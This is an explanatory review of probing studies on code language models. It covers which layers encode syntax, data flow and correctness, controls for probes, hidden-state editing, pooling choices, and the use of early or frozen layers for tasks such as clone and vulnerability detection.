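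It also helps to compare each layer with the embeddings that enter the model. The classification token has the same embedding in every method, so a probe on that embedding makes the same prediction for all of them. The average embedding of all the tokens is a harder baseline to beat, because it reflects how common "{" and `if` are in the method. Length is another control, since long methods tend to be more deeply nested. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, therefore compared their probe for the depth of a syntax tree with a prediction based only on the number of tokens, and the probe did better.

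### From four tasks to fifteen

An earlier study, *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021), probed BERT and three code models for four properties. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Property | Guessing | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 20 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| A token's type in the syntax tree | 5 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 85.5 |
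| Number of independent paths through the code | 10 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Whether a type name is misspelled | 50 | 86.9 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 97.2 |

No single layer was best for all four properties. BERT ranked first for length and second for two other properties. Karmakar and Robbes suspect this is because the code models had learned less about code than expected, not because BERT had learned a lot. Training on code helped most clearly with spotting misspelled types, where a GraphCodeBERT probe trained on 100 examples did better than a BERT probe trained on 10,000.

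The *INSPECT* study extended this to 15 tasks and eight code models with 84 to 223 million parameters. These are some of the results, again in percent, with the layers that tended to be best across the models:

| Property | Best layers | Guessing | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of keyword, operator or symbol | First | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 |
| Misspelled type name | Early | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 |
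| Number of independent paths | Early to middle | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 |
| Nesting depth | Middle | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 |
| Number of different variables | Middle | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | Late | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| One identifier replaced by another | Late | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 |

Three of the eight code models did worse overall than BERT. Probes for counts and complexity were much better at recognizing a count of zero than at telling other counts apart. The hidden states therefore seem to show more clearly whether a method contains a loop or a branch than how many it contains.

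Many researchers use a model's last layer as its representation of the input. In Karmakar and Robbes' results, the last layer was generally the best choice for CodeBERTa and CodeReviewer, and it often did well for detecting swapped tokens and wrong identifiers. The best layer was the second-to-last for BERT and layer 8 of 12 for UniXCoder, another code model. The last layer is therefore not a safe default, and some researchers have improved results on practical tasks by using earlier layers.

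### Middle layers and fine-tuning

Troshin and Chirkova probed BERT and five kinds of code model for eight properties. They used a token's hidden states to predict properties of that token, and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a function to predict properties of the whole function. Layers 4 to 10 were usually the most informative about syntax, data flow and where a variable is valid. The last layers were best for predicting a variable's original name after the researchers had replaced it with `var` throughout the code. Most of these models learned to fill in masked tokens from the last layer, which may explain why names are easiest to read there.

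Some of the accuracies are less impressive than they look. The probe on CodeT5 was wrong 1.4% of the time about whether a variable had been declared before use, but always answering "yes" would be wrong only about 10% of the time, according to the *INSPECT* paper. The probes did little better than a classifier that counts words at telling correct solutions to a programming problem from incorrect ones.

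Troshin and Chirkova also fine-tuned PLBART, an encoder-decoder model, for five tasks and probed it again. Fine-tuning for translation from Python to Java lost almost none of the information. Fine-tuning for code generation and summarization usually lost slightly more. The two classification tasks, finding defects and recognizing functions that do the same thing, lost the most. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the classifiers may rely on spurious features instead of syntax or meaning. A model may also be able to answer yes or no correctly without keeping most of the code's structure.

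Fine-tuning may remove information that a pre-trained model contains, so probing the pre-trained model's layers gives only weak evidence about what a fine-tuned version uses. The same limit applies to DietCode, which took its attention weights from CodeBERT before CodeBERT was fine-tuned.

Troshin and Chirkova also masked the punctuation in the code, including the brackets and semicolons that received so much attention in the pruning studies. Almost every probe on PLBART got worse, often falling to BERT's level or below, while masking keywords made little difference. PLBART's hidden states therefore depend heavily on punctuation, although code with masked punctuation is unlike ordinary code. The experiment also measured the accuracy of probes rather than the model's own output.

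### Decoder-only models

Karmakar and Robbes tried two decoder-only models, CodeGPT and CodeGen, but left them out because probes did poorly on them. They suggest that decoders may be harder to probe because they learn from a continuous stream of files rather than single functions. Most current language models are decoders, so results from small encoders may not apply to them.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) used linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to predict each token's type in the syntax tree, such as a loop or a function definition. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers, least accurate around layer 9 of 32 in Llama and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen, and more accurate again near the end. Yin and colleagues also compared hidden states for functions that do the same thing in different programming languages. These were most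 similar in the middle layers, roughly where the syntax probes did worst. They call these middle layers "concept layers" and suggest that the models turn code into a form that doesn't depend on the programming language, then return to syntax to write valid code.

However, similarity between hidden states can be misleading. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) found that even randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 in every layer of the three models they studied, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. After subtracting the average vector to correct for this, they measured how much more similar two solutions to the same problem were than two solutions to different problems. The difference was still largest in the middle and later layers, which supports Yin and colleagues.

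Diera and colleagues also trained linear probes on 7,735 solutions to programming contest problems in 11 languages. In CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probes predicted a problem's topic best from layers about halfway through the model, and they predicted the programming language easily from almost every layer.

### Why the studies disagree about syntax

Troshin and Chirkova place syntax in the middle layers, Yin and colleagues find it least readable there, and Karmakar and Robbes found no consistently best layer in 2021. Much of the conflict disappears when the results are sorted by what the probe had to predict:

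| Property | Models | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of keyword or symbol | Small encoders and encoder-decoders | First |
| Token's type in the syntax tree | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Earliest |
| Number of paths, nesting depth | Small encoders and encoder-decoders | Early to middle |
| Position in the syntax tree, data flow | Mostly small encoders and encoder-decoders | 4 to 10 |
| Topic of a problem | CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Middle |
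| Swapped tokens, wrong identifiers | Small encoders and encoder-decoders | Late |
| Name of a hidden variable | Mostly small encoders and encoder-decoders | Last |

A token's type in the syntax tree depends mostly on the token itself. The word `for` nearly always begins a loop, so a probe can do well in the first layer, where the hidden state is still mainly about that word. This would also explain how BERT reached 89.9% on a similar task without training on code. A token's position in the tree and its nesting depth depend on the surrounding code, so the model needs several layers of attention to collect the information. Both kinds of task are called "syntax", but they test different things. For English, where most probes of syntax look at sentence structure, the review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) found that the middle layers were the most common location for syntax among 56 studies.

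Probe results also depend on which hidden state is used. The classification token's hidden state contains only what attention has brought to it, averaging over all tokens blurs their positions, and a token's hidden state in a decoder can't contain information from later code. The last layers of a decoder also serve a different purpose, since the final hidden state is used to predict the next token rather than describe the current one.

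The type of probe is a further source of disagreement. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, object that linear probes assume a linear encoding. Instead of training a classifier, they used DirectProbe, which sorts hidden states into groups that each contain only one label. If the encoding is linear, the number of groups equals the number of labels. They tested pairs of a keyword and another token, using the distance between the two in the syntax tree as the label. The five possible distances required 9 to 13 groups, so the distance was encoded, but not linearly.

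This result is less general than Anand and colleagues suggest. When the other token was always an identifier, four of the eight models they report needed exactly five groups. Troshin and Chirkova repeated their experiments with a three-layer network as the probe, which clearly outperformed the linear probe only on data flow. Linear probes probably miss some information, but this alone is unlikely to explain why the studies favour different layers.

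### Information a model may not use

Even if a probe can decode a method's nesting depth from layer 5, a model could summarize `sortByDate` from the method's name alone. The depth would then be present in the hidden state without affecting the summary, just as a token can receive a high attention weight without affecting the output.

Diera and colleagues could easily identify the programming language from almost every layer. The language affects what a model should write next, but this result doesn't show which layers use it, or whether a particular prediction depended on it.

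*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probe results with performance on English grammar tests for 32 models. The syntax that probes could extract from a model did not predict how well the model did on the tests. If probes measured what models use, models with better probe results should do better on related tasks.

Anand and colleagues found a similar mismatch in code. Models with billions of parameters write better code than smaller ones, but their hidden states and attention weights revealed less about syntax. Anand and colleagues infer that the larger models rely on memorized code and shortcuts, but these models may instead encode syntax in a way that this method can't detect. The accuracies the paper highlights also come from the last layer, which may be a poor place to look for syntax because the model is about to predict the next token.

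### What the probe learned by itself

A probe can also do well because of what it learned during its own training. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Nothing in a model's training would lead it to encode random labels, so the probe can only succeed by memorizing each word's label. A probe's accuracy on the real task is convincing only if it is much higher than its accuracy on the random labels.

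In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) developed a stricter control for code. They trained a 350-million-parameter model to write short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data showed the grid before and after each program, but never the steps in between. The model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new examples. As it wrote them, probes predicted the robot's position and direction after each command, and whether the robot faced an obstacle.

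The hidden states might have contained only a list of commands, from which the probe worked out the robot's position. If so, probes should learn any set of command meanings equally well. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, recalculated the robot's path and trained new probes on the same hidden states. One version swapped "turn left" and "turn right". The other gave all five commands new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. The table combines the accuracy for position, direction and obstacles into one percentage.

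| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes did best with the real meanings, so the hidden states contained more than a list of commands. But the two-layer probe reached 82.3% on the real meanings and 76.1% on control meanings that the model had never encountered, so the 82.3% is much weaker evidence than it would seem without the control. The gap is wider for the linear probe, which has less capacity to compute the meanings itself.

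Probing studies also need to control for simple features of the input. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict from a prompt's hidden state whether the code the model is about to write will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts this better than guessing, so the probe has to be more accurate than a prediction based on length to show that it detects anything else.

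### Erasing and editing hidden states

Controls can show that the information is in the model, but only a change to the hidden state can show that the model uses it. One option is to erase the property. If the probe reads it along a direction $w$ of length 1, the researcher removes that part of each hidden state,

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 5) and the probe reads nesting depth from the first coordinate. Erasing it gives (0, 5). If the later layers use only the second coordinate, the output stays the same, and the model didn't use the depth at that point.

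After one direction is erased, others may still contain the same information, so the researcher has to keep training new probes and erasing the directions they find until no linear probe succeeds. Each step also removes anything else that shares the erased direction. Erasing random directions shows how much of the damage comes from disturbing the hidden state at all. Neither Karmakar and Robbes nor Troshin and Chirkova changed hidden states in this way, so their results show only what information is available in each layer.

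Another option is to edit the property instead of erasing it. Jin and Rinard describe a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues used probes to change the board position in the hidden states of a model trained on records of Othello games. The model's next moves fitted the changed board, which is much better evidence that the model uses the property than a probe's accuracy is.

Attempts to correct answers by editing hidden states have been less successful. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to them, including using the probe's own direction. None consistently changed how often the model answered new questions correctly, though the tests were small. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies correctness in code from diffusion language models, cites work by Roy and colleagues in which probe directions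 detected signs of hallucination but failed to correct it. One possible reason is that such a probe detects how easy a question is, and making the hidden state look like that of an easy question wouldn't give the model the missing answer.

For code models, the clearest results come from removing neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer. Yin and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for one programming language. They compared an existing method, which selects neurons by how active they are in each language, with their own, which multiplies a neuron's activity by the gradient of the loss. They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured the percentage of programming problems that the model solved in three attempts:

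| Neurons set to zero | Go | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| 1,260 selected for Go by activity | 33.9 | 47.0 | 45.1 |
| 315 selected for Go by activity and gradient | 4.3 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| 315 selected at random | 32.9 | 48.2 | 53.7 |

The 1,260 neurons were unusually active on Go, but the model could write Go almost as well without them. It relied far more on the 315 that Yin and colleagues found using gradients. The neurons identified for a language did not always affect that language alone, since removing those for Python also cut the success rate in JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%.

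Yin and colleagues did not run the same kind of test on the syntax their probe detected in the early layers. A researcher could erase a token's type from those hidden states and count the syntax errors in the code the model then writes.

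## Using early and middle layers of code models for tasks

Researchers use probes to find out what a layer contains, but probes can also perform practical tasks. If a small classifier can tell from a hidden state whether a function has a security flaw, a developer can use it to scan a project, whether or not the model itself uses that information. The developer only needs to know which layer and which positions supply the most useful vector.

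For a function of 512 tokens, CodeBERT's 12 layers produce 6,144 vectors of 768 numbers each. A classifier or search index usually needs a single vector, so the developer chooses a layer and reduces its vectors to one, a step called pooling. Suppose a layer holds (0, 1) for the classification token and (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1) for three code tokens. The simplest choice is the classification token's vector, (0, 1). Averaging the code tokens gives (1, 1), and taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (2, 2). With learned weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted sum is (0.9, 0.8). Taking the maximum preserves a feature that only one token has, which averaging can weaken.

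A search index stores one vector per function, turns each query into a vector and returns the functions whose vectors are closest. *SPENCER* (2025), a code search system, represents both functions and queries with the first token's vector from the last layer, after training that brings matching pairs together. This training is essential because a plain distance between vectors, unlike a probe, doesn't learn which directions in the hidden states to use. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, report that fine-tuning raised the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) in code search from 0.001 to 0.694 for CodeBERT and from 0.156 to 0.713 for GraphCodeBERT.

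### One token or the average

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *How to get better embeddings with code pre-trained models?*, compared pooling methods in the last layer of five models. They took the vector of the first or last token, as each model's developers recommend, or averaged all the code tokens, and trained a small classifier on the result. The tasks were to find vulnerabilities, recognize clones (functions that do the same thing) and predict whether a change to a project would introduce a defect. These are the F1 scores for clones, with the better of the two tokens for CodeT5 and PLBART:

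| Model | Layout | Single token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Encoder | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| CodeT5 | Encoder-decoder | 0.395 | 0.449 |
| PLBART | Encoder-decoder | 0.427 | 0.455 |
| CodeGPT | Decoder | 0.355 | 0.730 |
| CodeGen | Decoder | 0.346 | 0.778 |

Averaging was significantly better in 26 of 27 comparisons for each decoder, across nine datasets and three measures. For CodeBERT, it was better in nine comparisons and worse in four. A decoder's last token may be a poor summary because its final hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token.

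Detecting vulnerabilities remained difficult even with averaging. The best accuracy on Devign, a dataset of C functions with and without vulnerabilities, was 59.9%, while always answering "not vulnerable" would be right about 55% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend processing code and its comments separately and then combining the vectors. They attribute the benefit to each token attending more to itself when the inputs are separate, which they take as a sign of a richer representation. But a shorter input leaves fewer tokens to share the attention. The explanation also fails in one of their own tests, where CodeT5's tokens attended more to themselves with separate inputs but its accuracy at detecting mismatched comments fell from 84% to 73%. CodeGen's accuracy rose from 82% to 92%.

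### Identifiers instead of the classification token

In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and colleagues trained a BERT model from scratch on about 165,000 Java functions and used its attention to decide which tokens to pool. In layers 1 to 11, identifiers (the names of variables, methods and classes) received the most attention, mostly 30% to 45%. In the last layer, separators such as "{" and ";" received more attention than identifiers. The researchers proposed representing a function by its identifiers instead of by [CLS], because [CLS] received little attention.

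They tested this on clone detection. They froze BERT's parameters and trained only a linear classifier on about 900,000 pairs of functions. The new vector was the sum of the identifiers' hidden states, each multiplied by its attention weight. The table shows F1 scores, and those for [CLS] are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's percentage gains.

| Layer | [CLS] | Identifiers |
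|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Pooling layer after layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The 605% gain in layer 1, highlighted in the abstract, mostly reflects how little information [CLS] has collected after a single layer. The gain in the pooling layer was 4%. Identifiers also raised CodeBERT's F1 score from 0.63 to 0.76.

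The identifiers' vector worked almost as well in layer 1 as in the top layer. In layer 1 it is still close to a weighted list of names, so such a list seems to be nearly enough to recognize clones in this dataset.

Low attention to [CLS] was a weak reason to stop using it, because the attention that [CLS] receives shows only how much other positions draw from it. How much information [CLS] holds about the function depends on the attention it gives to the code, so it could hold an excellent summary even if no other token attended to it.

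The experiment also changed three things at once: it used many tokens instead of one, chose identifiers, and weighted them by attention. Sharma and colleagues did not test an average of all tokens or an unweighted average of identifiers, so the attention weights may have contributed nothing. Separators would have been the most informative comparison, because they received nearly as much attention as identifiers, and more in the last layer, but look much the same in every function. If separators had worked just as well, the choice of identifiers would not explain the gain, and if they had failed, high attention would be a poor guide to useful tokens.

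The result shows that identifiers carry information about what a function does, which the pruning studies also found when they removed variables. It gives little evidence that attention weights show which tokens a model relies on. The researchers used attention to find a representation that worked, but they note that identifiers may receive so much attention because they are so common. Because the linear classifier was new, its success doesn't show which tokens BERT uses for its own predictions.

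### Dropping the later layers

Grishina, Hort and Moonen (2023), in *The EarlyBIRD Catches the Bug*, tested a dozen ways of building the vector in CodeBERT, including the standard method of taking [CLS] from the last layer. They used [CLS] alone or all tokens, from one layer or from all 12, and combined vectors by taking the maximum or by learned weights. They also tried removing the later layers from the model. Unlike the two previous studies, they fine-tuned the model each time, with ten random seeds.

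Two of their four datasets, Devign and ReVeal, contain C and C++ functions labelled as vulnerable or not. Devign is nearly balanced, while 90% of the functions in ReVeal are not vulnerable. The other two datasets contain Python. In BIFI, the model has to distinguish three kinds of syntax error, and in the exception dataset it has to choose which of 20 exception types belongs in a gap in the code.

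Using the [CLS] vector from a single layer raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on Devign (layer 3) and 0.8 points on ReVeal (layer 1). Grishina and colleagues also took the maximum over all tokens in a single layer, which gained up to 0.9 points on ReVeal. Leaving out special tokens changed the results of this method by at most 0.1 points. Combining all layers helped less, gaining at most 0.6 points on Devign. Learned weights over tokens did worse than the standard method, perhaps because ten rounds of training were too few.

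The table shows the effect of removing the later layers and using [CLS] from the last remaining layer. The first row gives accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Layers kept | Devign | ReVeal | BIFI | Exceptions | Fine-tuning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61.7 | 89.2 | 96.7 | 75.4 | 1× |
| 11 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 1.0–1.2× |
| 8 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 | 1.3–1.7× |
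| 6 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −1.7 | −6.1 | 1.6–2.1× |
| 3 | +2.0 | +0.1 | −11.3 | −10.7 | 2.8–3.8× |
| 2 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −14.7 | −15.4 | 3.7–5.5× |
| 1 | −3.2 | +0.8 | −27.2 | −27.3 | 5.7–9.0× |

The Devign result is the most convincing because every version with 2 to 10 layers did better than the full model. But 63.7% accuracy is not far above the 54% from always answering "not vulnerable", and another model, CoTexT, reached 66.6%.

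The gains on ReVeal are harder to trust. The full model's accuracy of 89.2% is slightly below what it would get by labeling every function safe. The one-layer model reached 90.0%, but its F1 score, weighted by class size, fell by 1.2 points, which is consistent with it finding fewer of the vulnerable functions. The two-layer model is a better choice because accuracy and F1 both improved and fine-tuning was 3.7 times as fast. The paper's conclusion cites this speedup alongside the accuracy gain of the one-layer model.

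Reading [CLS] from layer 3 of the full model should give the same results as deleting layers 4 to 12, because those layers run after the vector is computed. The two versions performed similarly on three datasets but differed at several depths on ReVeal, which suggests that small differences on ReVeal are partly due to chance.

Grishina and colleagues suggest that early layers contain valuable information that the standard method discards. Devign has only about 22,000 training functions, so a smaller model may also overfit less. Because fine-tuning changed the remaining layers, the results show how much depth each task requires, but not what layer 3 contained before fine-tuning.

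### Freezing the earlier layers

Shi and colleagues left the model's bottom layers unchanged during fine-tuning instead of removing the top ones. They first measured how much fine-tuning alters each of UniXcoder's 12 layers. For 5,000 pieces of code, they averaged a layer's hidden states into one vector per piece and computed the similarity of every pair of vectors, before and after fine-tuning. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation near 1 means that fine-tuning barely changed which pieces of code have similar vectors in that layer.

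In all five tasks (code search, clone detection, summarization, code generation and line completion), the correlation was above 0.8 for the bottom nine layers and at least 0.95 for the bottom five. The top layer's correlation was at most 0.5, except in line completion, a task similar to what that layer had learned in pre-training.

The researchers then froze the embeddings and the lowest layers and fine-tuned the rest:

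| Layers frozen | Parameters trained for search | Search (MRR) | Clones (F1) | Summaries (BLEU) | Generation (BLEU) | Completion (similarity to the real line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.9 million | 0.720 | 0.95 | 19.15 | 33.82 | 51.92 |
| 5 | 49.6 million | 0.726 | 0.95 | 19.18 | 34.36 | 51.66 |
| 7 | 35.4 million | 0.725 | 0.94 | 19.37 | 32.92 | 51.32 |
| 9 | 21.3 million | 0.718 | 0.93 | 19.18 | 31.33 | 51.13 |
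| 11 | 7.1 million | 0.694 | 0.94 | 19.10 | 27.71 | 49.49 |

In the first row, the embeddings are trainable too. Freezing nine layers barely reduced the search and summarization scores but lowered the generation score by 7%. Freezing 11 layers lowered the generation score by 18%. Shi and colleagues recommend freezing seven layers.

With nine layers frozen, training for code search took 25 minutes instead of 2 hours 35 minutes. Each pass through the data took about half as long, and the model needed three passes instead of nine. The number of passes dropped from eight to three when the researchers froze three layers instead of two, so some of this saving may be due to chance.

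A layer that changes little in fine-tuning can still be essential. The fine-tuned model runs all nine frozen layers, and the top three work on their output. The experiment shows that the lower layers are good enough for most of these tasks without fine-tuning. Removing them would test whether the model relies on them. Freezing layers saves time only in training, while removing the later layers also makes the model faster to use.

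Fine-tuning can erase information from a model's top layers. After fine-tuning for search, a probe's accuracy at predicting the number of independent paths through the code fell from 89.8% to 62.2%, while probes for token types and syntax lost at most half a point. A developer who wants to use one vector for several purposes may therefore do better to take it from a layer below the top of a fine-tuned model.

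### Why a middle layer can beat the last

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared every layer of several language models on 32 English text tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

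Their explanation is that middle layers discard noise but retain what matters, while the last layer can become too specialized in predicting tokens. To measure how much a layer compresses its input, they stack its hidden states as the rows of a matrix $Z$, find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and compute an entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

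Here $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction $i$. If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.17, so the layer is highly compressed.

In Pythia, a decoder, the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues attribute this to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the earlier ones. Results from image models partly support this explanation. AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, has the same dip and does best in its middle layers, while four image models trained in other ways do best in their last layers.

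But BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and its middle layers still outperform its last one, so compression can't be the whole explanation. The training objective doesn't fully explain the middle layers' advantage either. The image model BEiT was trained to reconstruct masked patches, much as BERT was trained to fill in masked words, yet BEiT's last layer performed best.

A single very long vector can also distort the entropy, because it can dominate the total squared length and make a layer look compressed even if the other vectors are varied. Part of the dip in decoders may come from attention sinks with a few very large coordinates, like the one in GPT-2, rather than from the removal of noise.

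### Judging generated code

Several studies predict whether code will work from the hidden states a large code model produces while writing it. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices of vector, the last token's hidden state and the average hidden state over the response.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, trained a small classifier on single tokens from five models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They compared layers in three of the models, each of which has 32 layers. For self-contained programming problems, the best layer was 16 in Code Llama, 20 in DeepSeek Coder and 28 in Magicoder. For code that has to fit into an existing project, it was layer 28 in DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder and the last layer in Code Llama. Layer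 28 is close to the last layer, although they describe the middle layers as generally best.

The classifier's accuracy on project code was 75% to 86%, but always answering "incorrect" would do about as well, because between 75% and 88% of each model's solutions were wrong. The F1 scores show that the hidden states do add some information. Choosing the candidate that the classifier rated highest also raised the share of problems solved, for example from 63% to 67% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on self-contained problems.

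A separate language model can judge solutions more accurately than the classifier. When Bui and colleagues trained the classifier on one benchmark and tested it on another, it was right 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for OpenAI's o4-mini. However, o4-mini may have seen some of these problems in training. On new problems from the same benchmark, the gap was smaller, with 73% to 79% for the classifier and 75% to 86% for o4-mini. The classifier's advantage is speed, since it needs only 0.6 milliseconds per solution once the code is written.

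Some information about whether the code will be correct is present before the model writes anything. Given one problem that Qwen3-4B would solve and one it would fail, the probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* ranked the solvable one higher 88% of the time, or 84% after a correction for prompt length. Since there was no code to inspect yet, the probe probably detected how hard the problem was for the model.

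*A Heckler in the Hidden State* comes closer to testing correctness itself by making small changes to the code's meaning. These tests suggest that the probe's signal reflects more than style, but it had no consistent advantage over the model's own confidence. In six diffusion models, the signal was generally strongest beyond the early layers. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states didn't reliably improve the code, while subtracting it made the code worse. That could mean the models use this information, but pushing hidden states in an unhelpful direction can also make the code worse for other reasons.

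### When the last layer is the better choice

The last layer is usually the right choice when fine-tuning has trained it for the task, as in *SPENCER*, where the training loss acts directly on that layer's vectors. Developers can also train earlier layers for the task. In *MoSE*, Gurioli, Pennino and colleagues (2025) built a billion-parameter code encoder with several exits and used the higher layers to guide the lower ones during training. A user can then stop at an earlier layer to save time, with some loss of accuracy.

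Tasks with several classes may also need the full depth. On syntax errors and exception types, Grishina and colleagues improved on the standard vector with only one single-layer method, taking the maximum over the tokens of the last layer, and the gains were just 0.1 and 0.2 points. Code generation also needs the top layers, and it benefits from training more of them than search does.

For a frozen model, the choice of layer is easy to test because one run produces the hidden states of every layer. The developer can train a classifier on each layer and compare them on validation data, since choosing the best of 12 or 32 layers on the final test data would exaggerate the gain. An early layer saves computing time only if the model can stop there. A model that wrote the code itself has already run all its layers, so reading layer 16 instead of layer 32 saves no computing time.
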